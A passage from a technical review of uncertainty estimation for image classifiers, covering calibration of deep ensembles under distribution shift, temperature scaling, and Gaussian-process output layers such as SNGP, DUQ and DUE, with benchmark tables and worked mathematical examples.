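| MC dropout | 0.021 | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.109 |
| MC dropout, last layer | 0.069 | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.123 |
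| Variational inference | 0.029 | 0.064 | 0.187 | – |
| Variational inference, last layer | 0.058 | 0.135 | 0.275 | 0.148 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.053 |

On CIFAR-10, the ensemble's advantage over the baseline grows from 0.026 at the lower quartile to 0.178 at the upper quartile. Temperature scaling and MC dropout do slightly better than the ensemble at the lower quartile, and MC dropout matches it at the median, so the reason to prefer an ensemble is its performance on the harder corruptions.

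Temperature scaling works well on clean and mildly corrupted images, but its ECE climbs steeply as the corruption gets worse. It even gave a worse Brier score than no correction on a dataset of ad clicks, where Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by replacing some of the categories with random ones.

That dataset was also a partial exception for ensembles. They ranked the ads best, but their upper-quartile ECE of 0.141 was no better than the baseline's 0.135, and MC dropout overtook them on the Brier score once more than 60% of the categories were random. On rotated and shifted MNIST digits, variational inference did best by a wide margin, though it was hard to train on larger problems.

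Ensembles did best on a harder test that mixed bacterial DNA from ten known classes with DNA from 60 unknown ones. Even so, fewer than 65% of their predictions with a confidence of 0.9 or more were correct.

An ensemble of ten networks needs ten times the computation and storage of one. Ovadia and colleagues tried up to 50 members and found that five were enough for most of the gain. To check whether the ensemble did better simply because it had more weights, they also tested single networks with twice as many filters per layer. These were no more accurate and no better calibrated under medium and strong corruption.

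### Newer results on corrupted and natural images

Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, repeated part of this comparison with an 18-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10, using the clean test images and the most severe level of corruption. They added BatchEnsemble, a popular attempt to get an ensemble for little more than the price of one network. Its members share one weight matrix $W$ per layer, and each member rescales the rows and columns of that matrix with two short vectors of its own:

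$$W_i = W \circ (r_i s_i^{\top}),$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the matrices entry by entry. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, four separate networks need about 1,049,000 weights, while a BatchEnsemble with four members needs about 266,000.

| Model | ECE, clean | ECE, most severe corruption | NLL, most severe corruption | Disagreement, most severe corruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.034 | 0.323 | 2.55 | – |
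| MC dropout | 0.021 | 0.251 | 2.05 | 0.088 |
| BatchEnsemble | 0.032 | 0.308 | 2.36 | 0.008 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.007 | 0.206 | 1.68 | 0.176 |

The deep ensemble was the best calibrated on both clean and corrupted images, but corruption raised its ECE from 0.007 to 0.206. Its accuracy on the corrupted images was 57.5%, so if nearly all of the calibration error is overconfidence, its average confidence was about 78%. Its ECE was lower than the single network's by 0.027 on clean images and 0.117 on corrupted ones, but the relative reduction fell from 79% to 36%.

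The NLL column is perhaps more informative. Under severe corruption, the single network and BatchEnsemble had a worse NLL than a uniform guess (2.30), while the deep ensemble did clearly better.

On SVHN, the deep ensemble raised AUROC from 0.893 to 0.924. BatchEnsemble stayed at 0.888, and MC dropout at 0.884.

BatchEnsemble's members hardly disagree, so averaging them does little. In a smaller experiment on MNIST, Zamyatin and colleagues found that the members gave almost identical predictions and had nearly parallel weights. But they trained fairly small networks for 75 epochs, and the original BatchEnsemble paper had reported better results with wider networks and much longer training. It is still unknown whether the members become more diverse at that scale.

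Blur and noise are also artificial. Roschewitz and colleagues instead tested eight tasks with natural shifts, such as a new hospital scanner or photographs from another region. They built each ensemble from three networks, drawn at random from those they had already trained. These ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members, whichever correction method they combined with ensembling. Ensembles of classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models gave the best results overall.

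The same study compared ensembling with changes to the training loss. Label smoothing replaces the target of 1 for the true class with a slightly lower number (0.955 for ten classes at the strength used in the study), and entropy regularization rewards the network for spreading its probabilities. A single network trained with both had the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks when its confidences were not corrected after training. After a correction such as temperature scaling, ensembling still helped, but no special loss consistently beat the ordinary one.

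Ensembles do not always help enough to make the confidences usable. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of classifiers for satellite images, found that ensembles left much of the miscalibration under heavy cloud uncorrected. In their 2026 survey, Gillis and Trappenberg still call deep ensembles the gold standard.

### Can averaging make calibration worse?

Averaging lowers confidence whether or not the members were overconfident to begin with. Rahaman and Thiery (2020), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, showed the consequence with ResNets on CIFAR-100:

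| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Single networks | 70.8% | 9.8% |
| Ensemble of these networks | 78.4% | 5.9% |
| Single networks after temperature scaling | 70.8% | 2.1% |
| Ensemble of the scaled networks | 78.4% | 13.2% |
| Ensemble with temperature scaling after averaging | 78.4% | 3.4% |

Ensembling the overconfident networks improved calibration. Ensembling the well-calibrated ones made it six times worse.

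A short argument from Wu and Gales (2021), in *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?*, shows why this had to happen. The ensemble's confidence on an image can't exceed the average confidence of its members, because each member's probability for the ensemble's label is at most that member's own maximum:

$$\max_k \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_{m,k} \;\le\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \max_k p_{m,k}.$$

The scaled networks had an accuracy of 70.8% and an ECE of 2.1%, so their average confidence was at most 72.9%. The ensemble's average confidence could not be higher than that, yet its accuracy was 78.4%, so it was underconfident by at least 5.5 percentage points. More generally, if the members are calibrated on average, an ensemble that is more accurate than its average member must be underconfident.

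Wu and Gales found an ECE of 11.6% for an ensemble of LeNets on CIFAR-100. This fits the argument, since Guo and colleagues had found a single LeNet to be well calibrated.

The effect can also appear under shift. Rahaman and Thiery trained networks on only 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with mixup, which blends pairs of images and their labels and tends to make networks underconfident. On noisy test images, the single networks had an ECE of 6.6% and the ensemble had 15.1%. The large gains in the 2019 benchmark thus depended on the members being overconfident, as ordinary networks usually are on corrupted images.

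Rahaman and Thiery's remedy is to average the members' probabilities first and then fit one temperature to the average. In their experiments the best temperature was always below 1, so it raised the confidence. The method cut ECE to 1.7% on the noisy images, though these covered only one type of corruption. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) confirms that giving all members a single shared temperature, chosen so that their average is calibrated, works about as well. Unlike scaling the average, scaling the members can change the ensemble's label.

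For shifted data, Roschewitz and colleagues instead recommend applying temperature scaling to each ensemble member before averaging, which consistently gave a lower ECE on their shifted test sets. On in-distribution images, scaling after averaging was better for five of the eight tasks.

The two findings are compatible. Averaging calibrated members makes the ensemble underconfident on familiar images, which can offset some of the overconfidence that arises when a shift lowers accuracy. But this underconfidence is a fixed side effect of averaging, so it may not match the drop in accuracy. Developers should scale after averaging if they expect mostly familiar inputs, but may prefer to scale first if they expect a substantial shift and can accept some underconfidence on familiar images.

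### Could one larger network do the same?

Abe and colleagues accept that an ensemble outperforms its individual members but doubt that it offers anything a better single network would not. They trained five-member ensembles of ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet, and tested them on corrupted images and on newly collected images of the same classes.

As expected, the ensemble members disagreed more on shifted images. But when Abe and colleagues compared familiar and shifted images on which the members had the same average uncertainty, disagreement differed by a few percentage points at most. So disagreement rose under shift only because each member was less certain on its own. It gave little information about whether an image was shifted beyond what the members' average uncertainty provided.

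An ensemble of four 18-layer ResNets and a single wider network with about the same Brier score improved on largely the same images, relative to one small ResNet. The correlation between their gains was 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on a newly collected test set.

Finally, they plotted performance on shifted data against performance on familiar data for more than 200 single networks and for the ensembles. The ensembles followed the same trend as the single networks in accuracy, NLL and Brier score. On this evidence, ensembles do better under shift by about as much as one would predict from their better results on familiar images.

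This seems to contradict Ovadia and colleagues, whose wider networks did not catch up with the ensemble. But doubling the number of filters gives a network only about four times as many weights, while their ensemble had ten times as many, and they did not match the two on clean performance. Their control shows only that some extra width is not enough, whereas Abe and colleagues studied single networks that performed as well as the ensemble on clean data.

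The objection is weaker for calibration error and for unknown classes. Among single networks, ECE on familiar images hardly predicted ECE on shifted ones, so Abe and colleagues could not use ECE for the comparison and used a squared calibration error instead. All their shifted images belonged to known classes, so their results do not show that a larger network would match the ensemble's gain on SVHN.

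Abe and colleagues concede that ensembling reliably improves a network, and that training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward. With a fixed budget, whether it is better to add members or use a larger model may depend on scale. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) fits curves to the loss of language models and predicts that, beyond some size, using the budget for more members gives a lower loss than using it for a larger model. The prediction holds only if the curves remain valid at that size, and it concerns loss rather than calibration under shift.

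Abe and colleagues' result on disagreement is harder to address, because many systems use disagreement to measure epistemic uncertainty. An ideal measure would be higher on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones, even when the members' average uncertainty is the same. Abe and colleagues showed that exact Bayesian inference has this property in a case where they could compute it. Exact inference is infeasible for a whole deep network, but a good approximation is feasible for the last layer alone.

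## How does a Gaussian-process output layer produce its uncertainty?

A Gaussian process (GP) is a probability distribution over functions. Before training, it gives weight to a wide range of functions. Each training example shifts the weight towards functions that pass close to it, so the likely functions have similar values near the training examples and different values elsewhere. The spread of these values at a new input is the model's uncertainty there. In a GP output layer, the functions map the network's features to the class scores.

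### The mean and variance of a Gaussian process

Under a GP, the function values at any finite set of inputs have a joint normal distribution. The kernel $k(x,x')$ is the covariance between the values at $x$ and $x'$. The usual choice in this field is the radial basis function (RBF) kernel:

$$k(x,x') = \sigma_f^2 \exp\left(-\frac{\|x-x'\|^2}{2\ell^2}\right).$$

The function takes similar values at nearby inputs, and this similarity fades with distance until the values are unrelated. The length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly it fades, and the signal variance $\sigma_f^2$ sets how large the function values typically are.

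Suppose there are $N$ training inputs, and each target is the function value plus noise of variance $\sigma_n^2$. Let $y$ be the list of targets, $K$ the $N \times N$ matrix of covariances between training inputs, and $k_*$ the list of covariances between a new input $x_*$ and the training inputs. Ober, Rasmussen and van der Wilk (2021), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*, give the mean and variance at the new input as

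$$\mu(x_*) = k_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} y, \qquad v(x_*) = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1} k_* .$$

The simplest case is a single training point at 0 with a target of 2. With $\ell = \sigma_f^2 = 1$ and a noise variance of 0.1, the predictive mean is $2k/1.1$ and the predictive variance is $1-k^2/1.1$, where $k$ is the covariance between the test input and the training point.

| Distance from the training point | Covariance | Mean | Variance |
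|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.82 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 1.10 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 1.00 |

At the training point, the mean is slightly below 2 because the model treats part of the target as noise. At distance 3, the mean and variance are almost back to 0 and 1, their values before training. An ordinary output layer, by contrast, often produces larger scores far from the data.

The formula for the variance does not include the targets. With fixed kernel settings, ten training points in one place lower the variance by the same amount whether their targets agree or conflict. The variance therefore measures a lack of nearby data, not how noisy the labels are.

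Liu and colleagues give a worst-case argument that favours uniform predictions outside the training data, and conclude that a good model must be distance-aware. By their definition, some measure of the model's uncertainty must be a monotonic function of the average distance between the input and the training data. Their classic example is a GP with an RBF kernel, though it fits the idea better than the exact wording. Suppose half of the training inputs lie at −10 and half at 10. The average distance is 10 both at 0, where there is no data, and at 10, where half the data lies. The GP's variance depends mainly on the nearest training points, which is more useful, so it is close to 1 at 0 and close to 0 at 10.

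### From pixels to features

The formulas require inverting an $N \times N$ matrix, where $N$ is the number of training points, and the work grows with the cube of $N$. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the matrix has 2.5 billion entries and inverting it takes on the order of $10^{14}$ operations. If the network's features change during training, the matrix changes too. *Adversarial Examples, Uncertainty, and Transfer Testing Robustness* (Bradshaw, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2017) puts the practical limit for ordinary GPs at a few thousand data points.

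Pixel distance is also a poor measure of similarity. Moving a photograph of a cat a few pixels to the side changes many of its 3,072 numbers, but it still shows the same cat. Deep kernel learning therefore applies the kernel to the features $h(x)$ of a network:

$$k_{\text{deep}}(x,x') = k\bigl(h(x),h(x')\bigr).$$

Classification adds another difficulty because the exact formulas assume targets with normally distributed noise, and class labels do not fit that assumption. A GP classifier therefore needs an approximation even on a small dataset.

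### The hybrid network

Bradshaw and colleagues replaced the output layer of a convolutional network with one Gaussian process (GP) per class. On MNIST, the network turned each image into 100 features, which all ten GPs took as input.

To reduce the computation, they used inducing points, a small set of artificial inputs that stand in for the training set. The model learns a normal distribution over the function values at these points and uses the kernel to interpolate everywhere else. With $m$ inducing points, the computation falls from the order of $N^3$ to $m^2N$, a factor of 250,000 for 50,000 images and 100 inducing points.

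Training adjusts the network's weights, the positions of the inducing points and the distribution over their function values, all at once. It maximizes a lower bound on the log probability of the training labels:

$$\log p(Y) \ge \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{q(f_i)}\bigl[\log p(y_i \mid f_i)\bigr] - \mathrm{KL}\bigl(q(f_Z)\,\|\,p(f_Z)\bigr).$$

Here $f_i$ stands for the function values at image $i$, $f_Z$ for those at the inducing points, $p(f_Z)$ for their distribution before training, and $q$ for the learned approximation. The sum is higher when the functions predict the labels well. The Kullback–Leibler term penalizes differences between $q$ and $p(f_Z)$, so the function values stay uncertain unless the data support a change. Because the first term is a sum over images, the model can be trained in small batches, like any other network.

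The remaining step turns ten function values into class probabilities. Instead of a softmax, Bradshaw and colleagues used the robustmax:

$$p(y=k \mid f) = \begin{cases} 1-\beta & \text{if } f_k \text{ is the largest value},\\[2pt] \dfrac{\beta}{K-1} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

If $\pi_k$ is the probability that function $k$ has the largest value, the model's prediction for class $k$ is $(1-\beta)\pi_k + \frac{\beta}{K-1}(1-\pi_k)$. In a two-class version of the earlier example, the single training point is a cat, with a target of 2 for the cat function and −2 for the dog function, and $\beta$ is 0.001. At the training point, the two means are 3.64 apart and the variances are small, so the cat function is almost certainly larger and the confidence is 0.999. The confidence falls to 0.97 at distance 1 and to 0.51 at distance 3, where the two functions have nearly the same distribution.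 With ten classes, the predicted probability of each class approaches 0.1 far from all data.

Under the robustmax, only the order of the function values matters. A larger gap between the values raises confidence only if it makes their order more certain. Almost all of the model's uncertainty must therefore come from the variances of these values. Bradshaw and colleagues also include a noise term in the kernel, which leaves some variance even at the training points.

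The constant $\beta$ also gives every class a minimum probability. With $\beta = 0.001$ and ten classes, this minimum is about 0.00011, so the NLL of a single image cannot exceed about 9.1, whereas a softmax network's NLL has no upper limit. If a hybrid network has a lower NLL than a softmax network on difficult images, part of the difference may come from this minimum rather than from the GP. The same minimum could be added to any classifier.

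The hybrid was harder to train than an ordinary network. Bradshaw and colleagues could not train a 40-layer version from random weights on CIFAR-10, so they first trained the network with an ordinary output layer for 225 or 300 epochs (passes through the training data) and then switched to the GP.

Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Deep Additive Kernel Learning to Last-Layer Bayesian Neural Networks*, put a GP layer with 512 inducing points on a pretrained network for CIFAR-100 and got 1% accuracy. The negative log-likelihood was 4.605, the logarithm of 100, which is what a uniform prediction gives on every image. The expected calibration error was 0.003, the best of all their models, because a uniform guess is calibrated when the classes are equally common. They argue that a fixed number of inducing points covers a high-dimensional feature space poorly. Their own method, a sum of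 one-dimensional GPs, trained without this problem.

### SNGP

In 2020, Liu, Lin and colleagues introduced SNGP in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*. They wanted a GP layer that developers could train almost exactly like an ordinary layer, so they approximated the kernel itself instead of using inducing points.

**Random Fourier features.** The approximation passes the features $h$ through $D$ cosine functions with random, fixed settings:

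$$\Phi(h) = \sqrt{\frac{2}{D}}\,\cos(Wh+b).$$

The entries of $W$ are random draws from a standard normal distribution, and those of $b$ are uniform between 0 and $2\pi$. Multiplying these new features for two images and adding up the products gives approximately the RBF kernel. To see why, take one row $w$ of $W$ and use the identity

$$2\cos(w\cdot h+b)\cos(w\cdot h'+b) = \cos\bigl(w\cdot(h-h')\bigr) + \cos\bigl(w\cdot(h+h')+2b\bigr).$$

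The last term averages to zero over $b$, and the other term averages over $w$ to $\exp(-\|h-h'\|^2/2)$, the RBF kernel with a length scale of 1. Liu and colleagues used 1,024 cosine features, so the typical error for two distant inputs, whose true covariance is almost zero, is about $1/\sqrt{1024}$, or 0.03.

The score for class $k$ is now a weighted sum, $\Phi(h)\cdot\beta_k$, with 1,024 weights that have a normal distribution before training. (This $\beta_k$ is unrelated to the constant in the robustmax.) This turns a problem about infinitely many possible functions into one about a finite list of weights.

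**The Laplace approximation.** Training finds the most probable weights by gradient descent on the usual loss plus a penalty on large weights. The Laplace approximation then puts a normal distribution around these weights. Its covariance matrix $\Sigma_k$ comes from the curvature of the loss, and its inverse has a simple form:

$$\Sigma_k^{-1} = I + \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_{ik}(1-p_{ik})\,\Phi_i\Phi_i^\top .$$

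Here $p_{ik}$ is the predicted probability of class $k$ for training image $i$. SNGP computes this sum in one pass through the training data, during the last epoch. For a new image, the score for class $k$ has mean $\Phi\cdot\beta_k$ and variance $\Phi^\top\Sigma_k\Phi$. Each training image reduces the variance for images with similar cosine features and hardly affects it for others.

How much a training image reduces the variance depends on $p(1-p)$, which is small for confident predictions. Suppose 5,000 training images of one class have identical cosine features of length 1. If the network gives that class a probability of 0.99 on each image, the variance for a new image like them falls from 1 to 0.02. If the probability is 0.9999, the variance falls only to 0.67. A network that fits its training images almost perfectly can therefore have a rather high variance on familiar images too.

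**The mean-field step.** Getting the class probabilities exactly would require averaging the softmax over all likely scores. Liu and colleagues tried this with random samples and also with a one-line approximation, and found that the two performed similarly. The approximation divides the logits by a number that depends on the variance:

$$p = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{\text{logits}}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,v(x)}}\right).$$

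With two classes, a logit of 4 gives the following probabilities:

| Variance | Divisor | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 1.18 | 0.97 |
| 20 | 2.98 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 6.35 | 0.65 |

This amounts to temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each image.

The table also shows that the size of the variance matters. With a signal variance of 1, as in the 2020 version, the variance can hardly rise above 1, and the probability falls only from 0.98 to 0.97. Any larger drop requires the logits themselves to move towards zero. The later version therefore multiplies the kernel by an adjustable signal variance, chosen by minimizing NLL on held-out images. Liu and colleagues found that this value had little effect on detecting unfamiliar inputs, probably because scaling every variance by the same number leaves their order unchanged.

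Another drawback of random features is that they give the model a finite number of weights. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, point out that such a model becomes certain about all its weights once it has enough data, so its variance shrinks everywhere, including where there is no data. They fitted a curve to data with a gap in the middle. With 1,000 points, SNGP was very uncertain in the gap, but with a million, its uncertainty there was indistinguishable from that near the data. A model with inducing points stayed uncertain in the gap in both cases. It isn't clear how much this matters for image classifiers, since images of one class tend to have similar features, and 50,000 images may provide almost no information along many of the 1,024 directions.

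### Why a Bayesian linear layer is not enough

The Laplace approximation also works without cosine features. One can take a trained network, leave its features alone and put a normal distribution around the weights of its ordinary output layer. Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, studied this for two classes. With features $\phi$, mean weights $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, the logit becomes

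$$z = \frac{\mu\cdot\phi}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}\,\phi^\top\Sigma\,\phi}} .$$

This is the same correction as in SNGP, but the features of a ReLU network can grow without limit. Multiplying $\phi$ by a large number $\delta$ multiplies both the mean in the numerator and the standard deviation in the denominator by $\delta$, so $z$ approaches a constant. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that the confidence far from the data has a limit below 1, though that limit need not be near 0.5.

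In the earlier cat-and-dog classifier, the logit difference was 0.5 times the distance from the boundary. Suppose the weight of 0.5 now has a variance.

| Distance from the boundary | No variance | Weight variance 0.01 | Weight variance 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 (familiar cats) | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.99995 | 0.998 | 0.83 |
| 40 | above 0.99999999 | 0.9994 | 0.83 |

With a small variance, the model is still almost certain about the strange image at distance 40. With a large variance, its confidence in that image is at most 0.83, but its confidence in familiar cats drops even lower, to 0.80. Kristiadi and colleagues describe the same trade-off, in which a wider prior distribution lowers confidence far from the training data but also makes the model underconfident on ordinary data. The practical advantages are that the method needs no retraining and, for two classes, never changes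 the predicted label. For more than two classes, they have experiments but no theorem.

The same three researchers proposed a remedy in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (2020). They add a GP that corresponds to infinitely many ReLU features. Its variance grows with the cube of the distance instead of the square. The standard deviation then outgrows the logit, so the confidence tends to 0.5.

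An RBF kernel instead avoids the problem by keeping both the mean and the variance bounded. Far from the data, the mean returns to zero. In SNGP it only fluctuates around zero, because the cosine features reproduce the kernel imperfectly.

### Feature collapse

A GP output layer receives only the features computed by the hidden layers, so its variance depends on distances between those features. If the hidden layers give an unfamiliar image the same features as a training image, the GP outputs the same prediction and variance for both. Van Amersfoort and colleagues call this feature collapse.

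In the cat-and-dog example, the training cats lay around the point (6, 0), and a strange image lay at (6, 1000). The second coordinate doesn't help separate cats from dogs, so a network could discard it without increasing its training loss. The strange image would then have the feature 6, like the cats, and the GP would give it a low variance.

Van Amersfoort and colleagues produced such a collapse with two clusters of points in the plane. An unconstrained network squeezed the whole plane onto a line and moved a point from an empty area on top of one of the classes. Liu and colleagues found a similar problem with a 12-layer network on two interlocking crescents of points. With a GP output layer alone, the network's uncertainty still depended strongly on the distance from the decision boundary. It resembled a plain GP's uncertainty only when they also constrained the hidden layers.

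The constraint they aim for is the bi-Lipschitz condition, which limits in both directions how much the hidden layers can change distances:

$$L_1\, d(x,x') \le \|h(x)-h(x')\| \le L_2\, d(x,x'), \qquad 0 < L_1 < L_2 .$$

The lower limit rules out feature collapse because different inputs must have different features. The upper limit keeps small changes in the input from causing large changes in the features.

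Residual networks offer a convenient way to satisfy both limits. Each of their blocks adds a correction $g$ to its own input, so the output is $x + g(x)$. Suppose that $g$ never changes distances by a factor of more than $\alpha$, with $\alpha$ below 1. If two inputs are a distance $d$ apart, their corrections differ by at most $\alpha d$, so the outputs are between $(1-\alpha)d$ and $(1+\alpha)d$ apart. After $B$ blocks the limits are

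$$L_1 = (1-\alpha)^B, \qquad L_2 = (1+\alpha)^B .$$

Spectral normalization enforces the bound on $g$. The spectral norm of a weight matrix, its largest singular value, is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. After each training step, SNGP estimates this norm and, if the estimate exceeds a chosen limit $c$, multiplies the matrix by $c$ divided by the estimate. For example, if the estimate is 3 and the limit is 0.9, SNGP multiplies every weight in the matrix by 0.3.

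### What spectral normalization does and does not secure

Spectral normalization limits stretching but does not by itself prevent collapse. For example, a matrix of zeros has a spectral norm of zero and maps every input to the same point. The residual connections provide the lower limit on distances between outputs, but only if $\alpha$ is below 1.

Even then, the guarantee weakens quickly with depth. With ten blocks and $\alpha = 0.1$, distances can shrink to 0.35 of their original size or grow by a factor of 2.6. With $\alpha = 0.5$, they can shrink to 0.001 of their original size or grow by a factor of 58, so an unfamiliar image could still end up very close to a training image. A very small $\alpha$ would give a useful guarantee, but each block could then do little more than copy its input. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this tradeoff and treat $c$ as a setting to tune.

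In practice, even the conditions of the proof do not hold. Liu and colleagues needed a looser limit for convolutional layers to get the best results, and they ask whether another mechanism might be at work. SNGP also leaves batch normalization unconstrained. Van Amersfoort and colleagues found that batch normalization layers in trained ResNets can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12, and that 95% of the per-channel factors were above 1.

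The number of features is another obstacle to preserving distance. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, but the Wide ResNet that van Amersfoort and colleagues used has 640 features, so the network must lose some information. Liu and colleagues consider strict distance preservation impossible and probably undesirable, since a classifier has to ignore differences that don't matter.

The largest gap in the argument is that Liu and colleagues assume a distance $d$ that reflects meaningful differences between images, but spectral normalization limits changes relative to ordinary distance between pixel values. They argue that the two-sided condition usually preserves meaningful distances, but they do not prove it. An image of a cat may be closer in pixel distance to an image of a ship against a similar background than to an image of the same cat a few pixels to the left. An adversarial example is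 constructed to be close to an ordinary image, so this kind of distance awareness gives no reason to expect the network to be more uncertain about it.

Spectral normalization therefore encourages the right behavior without guaranteeing it, and is best judged by its results. Other networks do offer a guarantee. Reversible networks keep all the information in their input, but van Amersfoort and colleagues note that they use considerably more memory and can be hard to train. *A provable control of sensitivity of neural networks through a direct parameterization* (2024) builds the two limits into the network's design, so they hold for any weights.

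### Overfitting in deep kernel learning

SNGP uses the ordinary classification loss. Deep kernel learning instead trains the network and the GP together on the marginal likelihood, the probability that the GP gives to the training targets. Its logarithm, up to a constant, has two parts:

$$\log p(y) = \underbrace{-\tfrac12\, y^\top(K+\sigma_n^2I)^{-1}y}_{\text{data fit}}\; \underbrace{-\,\tfrac12\log|K+\sigma_n^2I|}_{\text{complexity penalty}} .$$

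Ober and colleagues tested the method with a small network on a one-dimensional problem with 200 points. The fitted curve was jagged, extrapolated wildly, and was worse than the curve from the same network trained on plain squared error. Supporters of the method had expected the complexity penalty to prevent such overfitting.

If the signal and noise variances are adjustable, the data-fit term provably equals $-N/2$ at the optimum for every kernel, so kernels can differ only in their complexity penalty. The penalty is smallest when all the points are highly correlated. An ordinary kernel has too few hyperparameters to correlate all the points this way, but a network can move all the training points close together in feature space. In one example, the learned kernel gave correlations close to 1 everywhere. Minimizing the penalty also encourages feature collapse.

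Wilson, Hu and colleagues (2025), who include the inventors of deep kernel learning, dispute the explanation in *Response to Promises and Pitfalls of Deep Kernel Learning*. They point out that the optimal signal variance depends on the targets and the kernel, so the complexity penalty still depends on how well the model fits the data. If it did not, they argue, even a simple RBF kernel would always learn a huge length scale and produce almost straight lines.

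A case with two points and no noise shows what each side has right. Compare a correlation of 0 with one of 0.99, choosing the best signal variance each time:

| Targets | Data fit, either correlation | Total, correlation 0 | Total, correlation 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | −1 | −1 | 1.65 |
| 1 and −1 | −1 | −1 | −3.65 |

The data-fit term is always −1, as the theorem states, but high correlation improves the total only when the targets agree. When they differ, the signal variance has to rise to 100, which raises the penalty. Wilson and colleagues are therefore right that training does not favour correlating everything regardless of the targets. This only partly helps with uncertainty, because in classification thousands of images share each label. The objective still favours moving those images together, and nothing in it keeps unfamiliar images away from them.

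The overfitting is also well established. Zhao and colleagues found that deep kernel learning became biased and overconfident outside the training data on a similar problem with 20 points. *Meta-learning Adaptive Deep Kernel Gaussian Processes for Molecular Property Prediction* (2022) likewise concludes that a deep kernel model can overfit while its measured complexity stays low.

Ober and colleagues found that training in small random batches reduces the problem and that treating the network's weights as uncertain too can remove it. Wilson and colleagues recommend choosing the training method to suit the task, for example training the network first and then freezing it, or maximizing a conditional marginal likelihood. Both sides agree that the result depends heavily on the training method.

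### DUQ and DUE

Deterministic uncertainty quantification (DUQ), from *Uncertainty Estimation Using a Single Deep Deterministic Neural Network* (2020), keeps the RBF function but drops the GP. It gives each class a centroid $e_c$, a running average of the features of that class's training images. The score for class $c$ is

$$K_c = \exp\left(-\frac{\frac1n\|W_c h(x)-e_c\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

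where $W_c$ is a learned matrix, $n$ is the number of dimensions of the centroid and $\sigma$ is a length scale. The predicted class has the nearest centroid, and the distance to that centroid is the uncertainty. With a length scale of 0.1, the setting in the software library *probly* (2026), an average squared difference of 0.01 per dimension gives a score of 0.61 and one of 0.09 gives 0.01. Unlike softmax probabilities, the scores can all be low at once.

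To prevent feature collapse, DUQ penalizes the network when the gradient of its summed scores with respect to the input is too large or too small. Liu and colleagues argue that this penalty can push each block of a residual network towards copying its input. *Nonparametric Uncertainty Quantification for Single Deterministic Neural Network* (2022) reports that DUQ with a 50-layer ResNet did not reach reasonable quality on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet until spectral normalization replaced the penalty.

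Deterministic uncertainty estimation (DUE), by van Amersfoort and colleagues, combines the inducing points of the hybrid network with the residual connections and spectral normalization of SNGP. It also applies spectral normalization to the batch-normalization layers. Before training, it groups the features of some training images into clusters, puts an inducing point at the centre of each cluster, and sets the length scale to the average distance between features. With this initialization, the model trains from random weights, which Bradshaw and colleagues could not achieve on CIFAR-10.

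On that dataset, DUE needs only ten inducing points for 640 features and runs 3% slower than a softmax network. The failure that Zhao and colleagues saw with 512 inducing points therefore probably had causes besides the number of points, such as the starting values, though CIFAR-100 is also a harder task. The dataset used for DUE also has ten classes. If each inducing point settles on one class, the variance in DUE depends mainly on the distance to the nearest class centre, much like the uncertainty in DUQ.

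Gillis and Trappenberg note that SNGP, DUQ and DUE share a weakness, which is that each learns a single set of features and doesn't account for uncertainty in those features. The members of a deep ensemble learn different features, so their predictions for an image can differ even when each member places the image close to its own training data. A GP layer on one network can't capture these differences, and Gillis and Trappenberg add that its uncertainty can be sensitive to the choice of architecture and training. Liu and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches by training several SNGP networks and averaging their predictions.

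## How do Gaussian-process layers compare on shifted and unfamiliar inputs?

A Gaussian-process (GP) output layer should make a network less confident when an image's features lie far from those of its training images. Bradshaw and colleagues tested this in 2017 by training classifiers on MNIST and running them, without further training, on digits from three other sources. The first was ANOMNIST, a set of 900 digits that one of the researchers drew in the MNIST style. The second was Semeion, which has 1,593 digits by 80 writers. The third was the SVHN test set, which has 26,032 house numbers that they shrank and converted to grey-scale. Every house number has a correct label for a digit classifier, though not for a CIFAR-10 classifier, so accuracy and negative log-likelihood (NLL) keep their usual meaning.

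The experiments compared a small convolutional network and a deeper one, each with a softmax output layer and with a GP output layer. Each table cell gives the accuracy, then the negative log-likelihood (NLL).

| Network | MNIST | ANOMNIST | Semeion | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, softmax | 99.0% / 0.04 | 78.1% / 1.13 | 24.9% / 9.61 | 30.4% / 4.69 |
| Small, GP | 99.3% / 0.04 | 83.1% / 0.82 | 32.0% / 2.84 | 27.6% / 2.15 |
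| Deeper, softmax | 99.6% / 0.02 | 88.9% / 0.46 | 45.0% / 4.84 | 37.1% / 2.84 |
| Deeper, GP | 99.4% / 0.04 | 86.7% / 0.86 | 31.7% / 3.46 | 23.2% / 2.60 |

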